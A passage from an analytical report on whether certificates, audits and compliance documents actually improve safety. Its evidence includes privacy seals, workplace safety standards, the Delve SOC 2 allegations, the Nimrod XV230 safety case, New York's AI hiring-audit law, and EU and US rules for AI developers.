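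Six of the flaws were ones that no remote scan could detect. For instance, the shop kept customers' card security codes in its database and stored its administrators' passwords as plain text. For problems like these, the bank has to rely on the shop's own answers to the questionnaire.

Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 live websites that take card payments, using a scanner that looked for 17 flaws without disrupting the sites. Of these, 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, since banks require it, but didn't confirm this. The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was not checking whether anyone had tampered with code loaded from other companies. An attacker would need some effort to exploit this. About 14% had the more serious flaw of accepting unencrypted connections.

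The live results include no uncertified shops for comparison. They are good evidence that a certificate doesn't guarantee basic security, but the certified shops could still be safer than they would have been without the scans.

### Why untrustworthy sites buy seals

A certificate that appeals most to the organisations that deserve it least can be worse than one that only misses flaws. Economists call this adverse selection, which arises when one side of a market knows something the other can't see. For example, a customer who knows he drives badly might buy more insurance. Similarly, a website with honest owners and a good reputation gains little from a privacy seal, but a site whose owners plan to abuse visitors' trust may gain a lot.

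Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on privacy seals. He was at Harvard Business School and is a different person from Lauren Edelman, the sociologist behind the theory of legal endogeneity. A seal should increase a visitor's confidence in a site only if

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy).

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Among roughly half a million popular websites, the opposite was true of TRUSTe, the best-known seal. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. Because 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it, a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

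Benjamin Edelman took his trustworthiness ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs a site offered to check them for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

The difference remained when he compared only sites with sign-up forms and downloads, which have more ways to fail such tests and may also be more likely to want a seal. A more serious objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged different things. TRUSTe's rules mainly covered privacy policies, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. The seal may have been accurate about what it certified and still have misled visitors, who probably took it as a sign of general honesty.

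TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared. It said it turned away 12% of applicants on average and that every site it certified had to change its policies, practices or website first. The study and TRUSTe could both be right, because if the worst sites are the most eager to apply, a certifier can improve each of them a little and still end up with members that are worse than average. TRUSTe's figures also don't show how many of the changes went beyond rewording a policy.

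TRUSTe's seal seems to have become less reliable as more sites joined. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by Benjamin Edelman's measure, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were by January 2006. He had no ratings from the early years, so he assumed that each site had always behaved as it did later. The pattern fits his explanation that a poor seal can survive because well-behaved early members give it a good reputation, which worse sites can then profit from until visitors notice. He repeated the main finding in a journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011).

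A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with three of the 287 sites carrying its privacy seal, or about 1%, being untrustworthy. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, an American business group that handles consumer complaints. With so few sites, though, the advantage over unsealed sites could be due to chance.

### Certified workplaces and injuries

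The best evidence in favour of certificates comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001. Like the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, it set requirements for an organisation's procedures but no maximum number of accidents. That makes it a good test of whether a certificate for paperwork and process predicts results.

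Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones that didn't, a selection effect in the opposite direction from TRUSTe's. Their injuries and illnesses then fell further after certification, which is a treatment effect. BSI, a certification company, reports that this later fall was 20% and that the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces.

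Comparing certified and uncertified factories can overstate the effect of certification if safer factories are more likely to seek it. Suppose that factories that don't seek certification average ten injuries a year, while comparable factories about to seek it average eight. If certification then cuts injuries by 20%, the certified factories average 6.4. They have 36% fewer injuries than the uncertified factories, but certification caused less than half of that difference.

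A company choosing a supplier can use the whole safety gap between certified and uncertified factories, because it only needs to know which factory is safer now. A government considering whether to make the certificate compulsory should count only the treatment effect, and even that may not carry over to factories that would never have volunteered. Compulsion would also remove the selection effect, because a certificate that every factory holds no longer distinguishes the safer ones.

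The study has some weaknesses. A factory may seek certification just after hiring a better safety manager, who would have reduced injuries anyway. Employers also report their own injuries to the government, so a certified factory might get better at classifying accidents as minor. It might just as well get better at recording them, and then the study would understate the benefit. Bureau Veritas, another certifier, says that an international association of certification bodies contributed the certification data. That gave the industry an interest in the result, but the injury figures came from the government.

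Certification doesn't always improve safety. Injuries at six Iranian companies were not clearly lower in the years when they were certified, though with so few companies a 20% fall could easily go undetected. Some certified workplaces elsewhere had many formal safety processes but few specific measures to prevent accidents, which looks like decoupling.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

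A promise is even easier to make than a certificate is to get, since no outsider has to approve it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants that had promised to look for and report their own violations of environmental law, to find out which ones then improved their compliance with the Clean Air Act.

Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

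The finding about threats can be reconciled with the experiment in Gujarat, where the plants facing the harshest penalties improved most. Short and Toffel studied threats made before a plant promised to police itself. A plant that makes this promise because a regulator is about to punish it may mainly want the regulator to leave it alone. In Gujarat, plants promised nothing, and under honest audits they could avoid the penalty only by polluting less. In both studies, closer monitoring went with better behaviour.

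A companion study by Toffel and Short, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants that committed to policing themselves had, on average, fewer accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic chemicals. Regulators also gave these plants less attention afterwards. Both effects were strong among plants with clean records, but the researchers found no evidence of either among plants with bad records.

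Regulators therefore seem to have relaxed mainly where they had good reason to. They could check the promise against their own records of past violations. A customer who sees only a supplier's certificate can't tell which suppliers warrant less scrutiny and may stop questioning the ones that need it most.

### What separates the good certificates from the bad

Having the client pay the certifier clearly did harm in Gujarat, but it can't be the whole explanation for bad certificates, because workplaces also hire the firms that certify their safety management. Duflo and colleagues say they know of no audit market where the client doesn't choose the auditor directly. Software suppliers likewise hire the auditors who write their SOC 2 reports.

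A more important condition may be whether anyone checks the certifier's work on real clients. The card brands' council tests scanning companies on a trial website before approving them, but a company can pass that test and later certify a customer whose database is exposed. The engineers in Gujarat checked real audits. TRUSTe relied largely on user complaints. It received 3,416 from January 2003 onwards and, according to Benjamin Edelman, concluded that none required a member to change anything.

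The certificate also has to be harder for a dangerous organisation to get than for a safe one. A factory with few accidents probably already has many of the procedures that OHSAS 18001 requires, while a careless factory would have to create them. But a spyware company can publish a privacy policy about as easily as a bank can. This may be why the safer factories sought certification while the less trustworthy websites sought seals, though no study has compared the two markets directly.

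Finally, a bad result must have consequences for the organisation, as it did for the dirtiest plants in Gujarat. TRUSTe, by contrast, revoked only two certificates in its first ten years.

An outsider can check for some of these conditions without repeating the certifier's work. It is a bad sign if an audit costs less than the tests it is supposed to include, or if nearly all the results fall just inside the limit. A high rejection rate, such as TRUSTe's 12%, is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends on who applies.

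Strict certifiers may also struggle to find customers. BBBOnLine was slow to approve applicants and had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Benjamin Edelman wrote. It then closed the programme to new applicants. Websites could get a seal from TRUSTe more easily. Unless buyers or regulators can tell a strict certificate from a lax one, organisations have little reason to pay for the strict one.

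## Case reports: Delve and the Nimrod safety case

A customer usually sees one supplier's report at a time and can't tell how the auditor produced it. Occasionally, a leak or an inquiry after an accident lets outsiders examine the whole process. Like a medical case report, an account of such an episode can show that a chain of events is possible and how one step led to the next. It can't show how common that chain is, because leaks and inquiries usually happen when something has gone wrong.

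In the Delve case, critics say the SOC 2 reports were copied from a single template. In the Nimrod case, engineers wrote a long safety document for one type of aircraft, but the document still failed.

### The accountants' warning

In February 2026, a month before Delve made the news, the American accounting profession's magazine, *Journal of Accountancy*, warned about fast, cheap SOC 2 reports, the attestations that software suppliers show to business customers. Its article *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of software vendors, some of which promise results in weeks or even hours. Most of the vendors are not accounting firms, so they can't sign the reports themselves. Some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to sign them.

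Such a network gives the auditor a reason to please the vendor. A single supplier hires an auditor about once a year, but a vendor could send the same auditor hundreds of clients, and could stop if too many of them fail or wait too long. According to the magazine, accountants may compromise their independence if they agree to unrealistic deadlines or if the vendor has promised clients a good result.

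Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from such a source would be "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". O'Brien and the other accountants quoted compete with the cheap firms, and they give no figures for how many reports are bad. Vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. The accountants partly agree, because software that collects evidence automatically saves everyone from sending dozens of screenshots. An auditor could use the time saved to test controls more carefully or to sign more reports.

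### What DeepDelver alleged and Delve denied

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023 to automate compliance work. It reached a $300 million valuation, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), and had more than 1,700 customers.

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed several hundred of those customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was public and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote to customers that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. He called the fraud claims false and said the customers' reports were still valid.

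The accusations reached a much wider audience in March 2026 through *Delve*, a Substack post by the pseudonymous DeepDelver (2026). DeepDelver wrote as an employee of a former customer, with help from people at other customers. The post alleged that Delve generated reports with the auditors' conclusions already in them, and that audit firms signed them without proper checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the allegation that some conclusions existed before the audit period ended.

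Delve rejected all this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. In a later post, quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026), it added that it had "never signed an audit report". The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests.

| Question | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | What both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reached the auditors' conclusions? | Delve, before any auditor saw evidence | Independent auditors, who test the controls and issue the final reports | Customers received draft reports through Delve |
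| Why do the reports share so much text? | Delve copied them from its own master | Customers adopt standard controls, and auditors supply the templates | Delve used templates |
| What are the ready-made board minutes and risk assessments? | False evidence that customers could accept unchanged | Starting points that customers must review and edit | Delve supplied them |

### What the leaked files can show

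The best-known figure in the affair is often misreported. Corporate Compliance Insights describes 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports as nearly identical. DeepDelver did claim that the reports differed only in a few details supplied by the customer, but the figure of 493 comes from a search for one stock sentence about security software. An ungrammatical sentence also appeared in 492 of the reports, and a nonsensical one in 493. These matches are good evidence of a common source, which Delve doesn't deny, but they don't show that the rest of each report was the same or that anything in the reports was false.

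The results of a second search are harder to explain away. The files included 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period of months. According to DeepDelver, all 259 said that the auditor could not test the same four controls because the company had not reported a security incident, lost a customer or significantly changed its key staff and their roles. If each company had a 95% chance of getting through the period without such a staff change, the chance that all 259 would do so would be less than two in a million, so the claim of no staff changes was almost certainly false for some of them.

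But the leaked files were drafts, according to Kaushik. A draft might contain standard sentences that the auditor is expected to replace after doing the tests. The files therefore can't show whether auditors tested anything before they signed, which is the most serious question. An investigator would need the final reports and the auditors' working papers to answer it.

A ready-made conclusion is a bad idea even in a draft, because an auditor who finds a problem has to notice the conclusion and rewrite it, while one who does nothing can leave it in. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained test results before the customer had described its own systems. Delve says auditors supply the templates, which could explain the identical wording but not why a draft would include a result before the test.

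### One customer's account

DeepDelver's description of being a customer is the part of the post most relevant to crowding out. The author is anonymous and has a grievance, and Delve says an attacker bought its product under false pretences to gather material for a smear campaign. But the account embarrasses its author, which makes it somewhat more believable.

The company wanted a SOC 2 report quickly so that it could sell to large customers. It negotiated the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, and Delve included certification to another security standard and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to those specialists, it would have paid them just $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company got only an automated scan.

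The ready-made policies described precautions that the company didn't take. The staff knew the policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway because they were too busy to spend about a week correcting them. Each employee did do some real safety work, spending about half an hour securing a laptop and taking screenshots to prove it.

When potential customers sent security questionnaires, Delve's software answered about 70% of the questions, partly by drawing on the inaccurate policies. Some answers described penetration tests and backup drills that had never taken place. Delve cites the same 70% as evidence that its automation works, but the software could have filled in the forms efficiently and still given false answers.

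Some buyers never opened the SOC 2 report, but others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The company then tried to do the work properly, couldn't finish in time and lost several sales. In the economic model, the buyers who accepted the report unread had reduced the reward for safety work, and those who asked for the documents restored it.

It is less clear that Delve's templates displaced anything. The company had been considering one of Delve's competitors, so without Delve it might have bought similar documents and a more demanding audit, or it might have delayed the whole project.

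### The response to the allegations

In early April, Kaushik apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work, and offered every active customer a free new audit and penetration test. It also made it clearer on its platform that templates are only starting points.

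These changes address several of DeepDelver's complaints, but they are not an admission of fraud, because an honest company might also pay for new audits to keep its customers. In the same statement, Kaushik maintained that the posts relied on fabricated claims and selected screenshots.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The Tech reports that Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, described this as "parting ways". The company behind LiteLLM, widely used software for AI developers, also left Delve and planned to get certified again through Delve's competitor Vanta.

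LiteLLM had a more pressing reason to reassure people. In late March, attackers stole its publishing credentials and released two versions containing malicious code, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, lost personal data in the attacks that followed. Two people sued Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker in federal court in Texas. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports that they allege Mercor relied on certifications LiteLLM had obtained through Delve, and that these were based on fabricated evidence.

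The plaintiffs treat LiteLLM's switch to Vanta as a tacit admission that its old certificates were worthless, but any company in that position would have wanted new ones. To connect Delve to the theft, the plaintiffs would also need to show that a proper audit would have prevented the theft. An honest auditor might not have checked how LiteLLM protected its publishing credentials if that was not among the controls LiteLLM's maker had chosen.

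In April, the claims were unproven and no court had found any defendant liable. The dispute appears to remain unresolved as of early December 2026.

The accounting profession moved faster, although its guidance didn't name Delve. US accounting firms must let other accountants review samples of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new advice to those reviewers from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Audits don't meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't fit them to each client's risks. The institute suggests that reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, compare several audits, often about five.

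This remedy is sensible because the fault is very hard to see in a single report. A customer who reads that a supplier had no staff changes has little reason to doubt it unless the same sentence appears in the next four reports too.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded before the crew could reach the airfield at Kandahar, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), describes in detail how a safety case can fail. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

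Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air pipe in a compartment near one of the tanks. The danger had built up over about 20 years. The pipe was part of the original design. A cooling system added later kept it hot for more of each flight, and mid-air refuelling gave fuel a new way to escape. Engineers had made each change for a good reason, but nobody had dealt with the combined risk.

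The safety case was a chance to do so. Three organisations worked on it between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, identified and assessed the hazards. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work and was responsible for the hazards that remained. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004 with about 40% of the hazards still marked "Open" and about 30% "Unclassified". For many of these, it had recommended only further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that the task was complete. The ministry, which had left the project to a fairly junior official with too little supervision, accepted the result. QinetiQ supported the decision without properly checking what BAE Systems had done.

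The list of hazards included a fire in the compartment where XV230's fire probably began. But the assessment treated a fuel leak there as improbable, although Nimrods regularly leaked fuel. The ministry's team later judged the outstanding risks on a basis that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate. A hot-air pipe had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, but nobody responded to that warning by reassessing the fire risk as a whole.

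Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He traced the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to look for evidence against it, so the work became a "paperwork" exercise. He also blamed the accident on years of cost cutting and reorganisation at the ministry, which had drawn attention away from safety.

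He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. That is plausible, but he was writing after the accident and knew which hazard mattered, while the engineers had about a hundred to consider.

The effect of the safety case also depends on what it is compared with. If Haddon-Cave is right, a careful analysis would have saved 14 lives. With no safety case at all, XV230 would probably have kept flying with the same fault, so the document's effect, *W* − *W*₀, may have been close to zero. It would be negative only if the work took engineers away from something that would have exposed the danger, or if people stopped looking because of the finished file. The second explanation is less likely than it first seems, because people already believed the aircraft was safe before the file was written.

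### Shorter documents or harder questions

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but proposed calling them "risk cases", since the word "safety" encourages the author to assume the system is safe. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" meant that the people who operate and maintain a system should help to write its safety case, instead of routinely leaving the job to contractors. He criticised audits that check only whether an organisation has followed a process. He also recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

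The engineer Nancy Leveson went further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that supports what one already believes. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe instead. She also pointed out that there was little careful research on whether safety cases work better than other methods.

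Her criticism fits the Nimrod team's assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. It fits the unresolved hazards less well. BAE Systems had listed dozens of ways the aircraft could be dangerous, but nobody resolved them properly, which can happen even when a team is told to look for dangers.

Tim Kelly, a specialist in safety cases, had described similar faults in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), including documents written to excuse an existing design and documents that nobody uses once they are finished. He treated these as bad practice rather than as reasons to give up the method. The Nimrod inquiry doesn't show whether he or Leveson is right, because it examined only one safety case, which went badly.

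### Copied documents and original ones

The Nimrod inquiry's findings about what each organisation did are better established than the Delve allegations, because the inquiry had access to records and witnesses. The Delve allegations rest mainly on leaked drafts and anonymous customers, and no court has tested them.

If DeepDelver is right about the auditors, though, the two cases have the same central fault. In each, someone settled on the conclusion before examining the evidence, and the independent checker let it pass. Copying makes this easier to do on a large scale, but the Nimrod team did it with a document written specifically for the aircraft.

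The new advice to peer reviewers would therefore not have helped with XV230, because a reviewer could have compared its safety case with four others and been reassured to find it different. A better check would have been to count the hazards still open and ask who had closed each of the others, and on what evidence. The same question would work on a SOC 2 report. An auditor who had done the tests could answer it even if every sentence in the report came from a template.

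## Early evidence from AI rules and standards

AI rules are too new to have produced evidence comparable to the two decades of restatements available for SOX. Researchers can usually check whether a company has published a required document and how specific it is, but they can seldom tell whether the document made anyone safer, because hardly anyone counts harms from AI the way governments count workplace injuries or breaches of patient data.

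New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, is the rule with the most evidence behind it. It covers software that scores or ranks applicants for jobs or promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by sex and race, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell applicants about the software.

### Employers with no audit on their websites

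In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that only 18 of the employers had posted an audit and only 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Some audits were hard to find, and emails to the employers turned up two that the students had missed.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. About a third of the 391 had no openings in New York at the time. More importantly, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails,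 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit and be keeping it private. It may have emailed applicants their notice, or may have posted the documents somewhere obscure. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell whether an employer has committed one. The researchers call this "null compliance".

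One employer said it had chosen not to use automated hiring tools for jobs in New York. This case is unusual in this record because the employer changed its practice and not just its paperwork. Whether the change helped applicants depends on how fair the human recruiters were, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit those recruiters.

### Why employers might hide a bad result

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

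Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 can comply by posting it, but doing so gives evidence to any rejected applicant who wants to sue. Posting nothing could cost up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more. Companies that disclosed weak controls under SOX faced a similar penalty for being candid.

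The published results look suspiciously good. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

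None of this proves that employers are hiding bad audits, but it is what one would expect if they were. The law may also have done some good that isn't publicly visible. An employer that pays for an audit, dislikes the result and replaces the tool has done real safety work, even though it has broken the rule on publication.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination.

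That can be consistent with only nine of the 386 ratios being low. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, for different races, sexes and combinations of the two, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across a large share of audits. The later collection was also much bigger.

Several employers appeared to have posted the same results. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably drew on shared calculations by one auditor. This may be legal, because the law lets employers pool data with others that use the same tool. But employers choose their own cut-off scores, so a tool could treat men and women almost equally at a company that interviews the top half of applicants and very unequally at one that interviews the top tenth. An applicant to the second company would learn little from an audit based mainly on the first.

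About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, which the law allows when there are too few records. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so such an audit would make almost any tool look fair.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left them out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If *s* people from a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

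*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

In the example above, suppose there were another 25 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40/125, or 0.32. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 65/125, or 0.52. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.64 to 1.04.

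On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure falls to 28%. A reassuring ratio may therefore mean little, though neither calculation shows that the tools discriminate. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when it lacked data on most applicants, and the researchers found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool.

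### How the city checked

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years and called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

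Nobody has ruled on those 17 possible violations, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the department's reviews were superficial. The comptroller blamed this partly on staff not using the department's own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulting the city's technology office, so the inspectors would probably have done better if they had followed their template.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could show whether an employer gives a tool's score as little weight as it claims. Wright and colleagues think it is not yet possible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

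### The EU's template for training data

The EU's AI Act relies on official templates more directly. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, must publish a summary of their training content on a six-page form from the European Commission's AI Office. The form covers the developer and the model, the sources of the data, and the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal material. A novelist, for instance, should be able to use the summary to find out whether a developer might have copied her books.

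The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The AI Office could not enforce it for the first year, and models already on the market have until August 2027.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for completed forms in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many large developers had released updated models since the template came out. They found four from smaller organisations and a similar document from Microsoft that didn't mention the AI Act, and graded all five using 242 questions. In the table, "transparency" means how clear, complete, consistent and correct a summary was, and "usefulness" means how easily people could find, understand and act on it.

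| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik, SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft (similar document) | 33% | 25% |

The form is evidently not too difficult to complete, since SpeakLeash, an open collaboration that adapts models for Polish, completed it. But the four developers that did so had less to lose than a large company that has to worry about copyright lawsuits. Bria AI, for example, trained its model only on licensed data, and the form requires relatively little information about such data. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rule required. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone, so these findings describe what developers did before there were penalties. More of them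 may have published summaries since.

The Microsoft document shows how a common form can make evasive answers easier to spot. When asked whether it had used public data, the company answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". That sentence might go unnoticed in a long report, but it is plainly an evasion next to four direct answers to the same question. Blankvoort and colleagues would have preferred a stricter form, because this one allows narrative answers that are hard to compare.

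High marks don't prove that a summary is true. The graders had only the documents, so a developer that left out an embarrassing source could score as well as an honest one, as long as it didn't contradict itself.

Developers can also sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. xAI signed the Code's chapter on safety and security but not the one on transparency. The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers matters such as a model's design, training process and energy use. The developer keeps the form up to date, gives parts of it to companies that build products on the model, and shows it to the AI Office on request, but doesn't have to publish any of it. Outside researchers therefore can't grade these forms as they graded the training summaries, and there appears to be no study of how developers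 have filled them in.

### Standards that arrived too late

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. The Act describes these duties in broad terms. A system must be accurate enough for its purpose, for example, and a human must be able to oversee it. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to turn these duties into technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law.

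The European Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committees missed that date. Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, and as that date approached, companies still had no full set of standards to follow. The EU responded with a regulation in 2026 that postponed many of the duties to December 2027.

A company doesn't need a European standard to check whether its hiring software rejects women more often than men. The delay therefore postpones safety work as well as paperwork at any company that would have started such checks only because the law required them. It also makes evidence on how these duties affect people's safety unlikely before 2028. Supporters of the delay could argue that companies would otherwise have paid consultants to guess what the law meant and then paid again once the standards came out. That would have been a waste,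 and some of the money might have come from testing.

Critics object more fundamentally that a technical standard can't settle a question about rights. A committee of engineers can specify how to measure the difference between a tool's selection rates for men and women, but how large a difference the law should tolerate is a political and legal judgement. The people affected by that judgement have little say in the committee, while companies that can afford to send experts to years of meetings have much more. If regulators then treat the standard as the meaning of the law, the result is the process Lauren Edelman described in American workplaces, but in this case the legislature intended it.

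New York's experience suggests that even measurement involves judgment. The city defined the impact ratio as each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could count as the highest. A more detailed standard would probably have prevented this, but employers still could not have used it to decide whether a ratio of 0.7 is acceptable.

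The critics' objection is strongest against standards in which a technical threshold obscures a judgement. Without a standard, though, each company makes the same judgement privately. Courts and campaigners can at least challenge a published threshold.

### Certificates for AI management

Companies can already get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for AI management. Auditors check the organisation's procedures but don't test how its models behave.

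Suppose a bank decides to accept loan software that wrongly rejects up to one good customer in five. The bank records the decision, names the person responsible and reviews the figures every quarter. It could satisfy the auditor while turning away thousands of people who would have repaid their loans. A rival with much better software but no records would fail the audit. The first bank is an example of the second form of decoupling, in which staff follow a policy faithfully but the policy does little to achieve its goal.

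There appears to be no published evidence on whether certified organisations cause less harm than uncertified ones, or whether harm falls after certification. The standard is only about three years old, so even the earliest certificates are recent. Injuries fell at workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, which is a reason for some optimism, but the same may not hold for AI. A factory manager can see from the accident book whether a procedure is working, whereas a bank that uses AI to screen loan applicants may never find out which of those it rejected would have repaid.

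A fair test would need a record of AI incidents at companies with and without certificates, and would have to adjust for differences in how well the companies report them.

### Laws that hold developers to their own promises

Legislators have mostly avoided writing detailed rules for the most powerful models. Instead, they require each developer to write its own in a frontier safety framework, which says how the developer will test its strongest models and respond to the results. For example, a framework might commit a company to extra security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

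California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and it bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. They must also send the state a risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law covers catastrophes, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

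New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it closer to California's law, but developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

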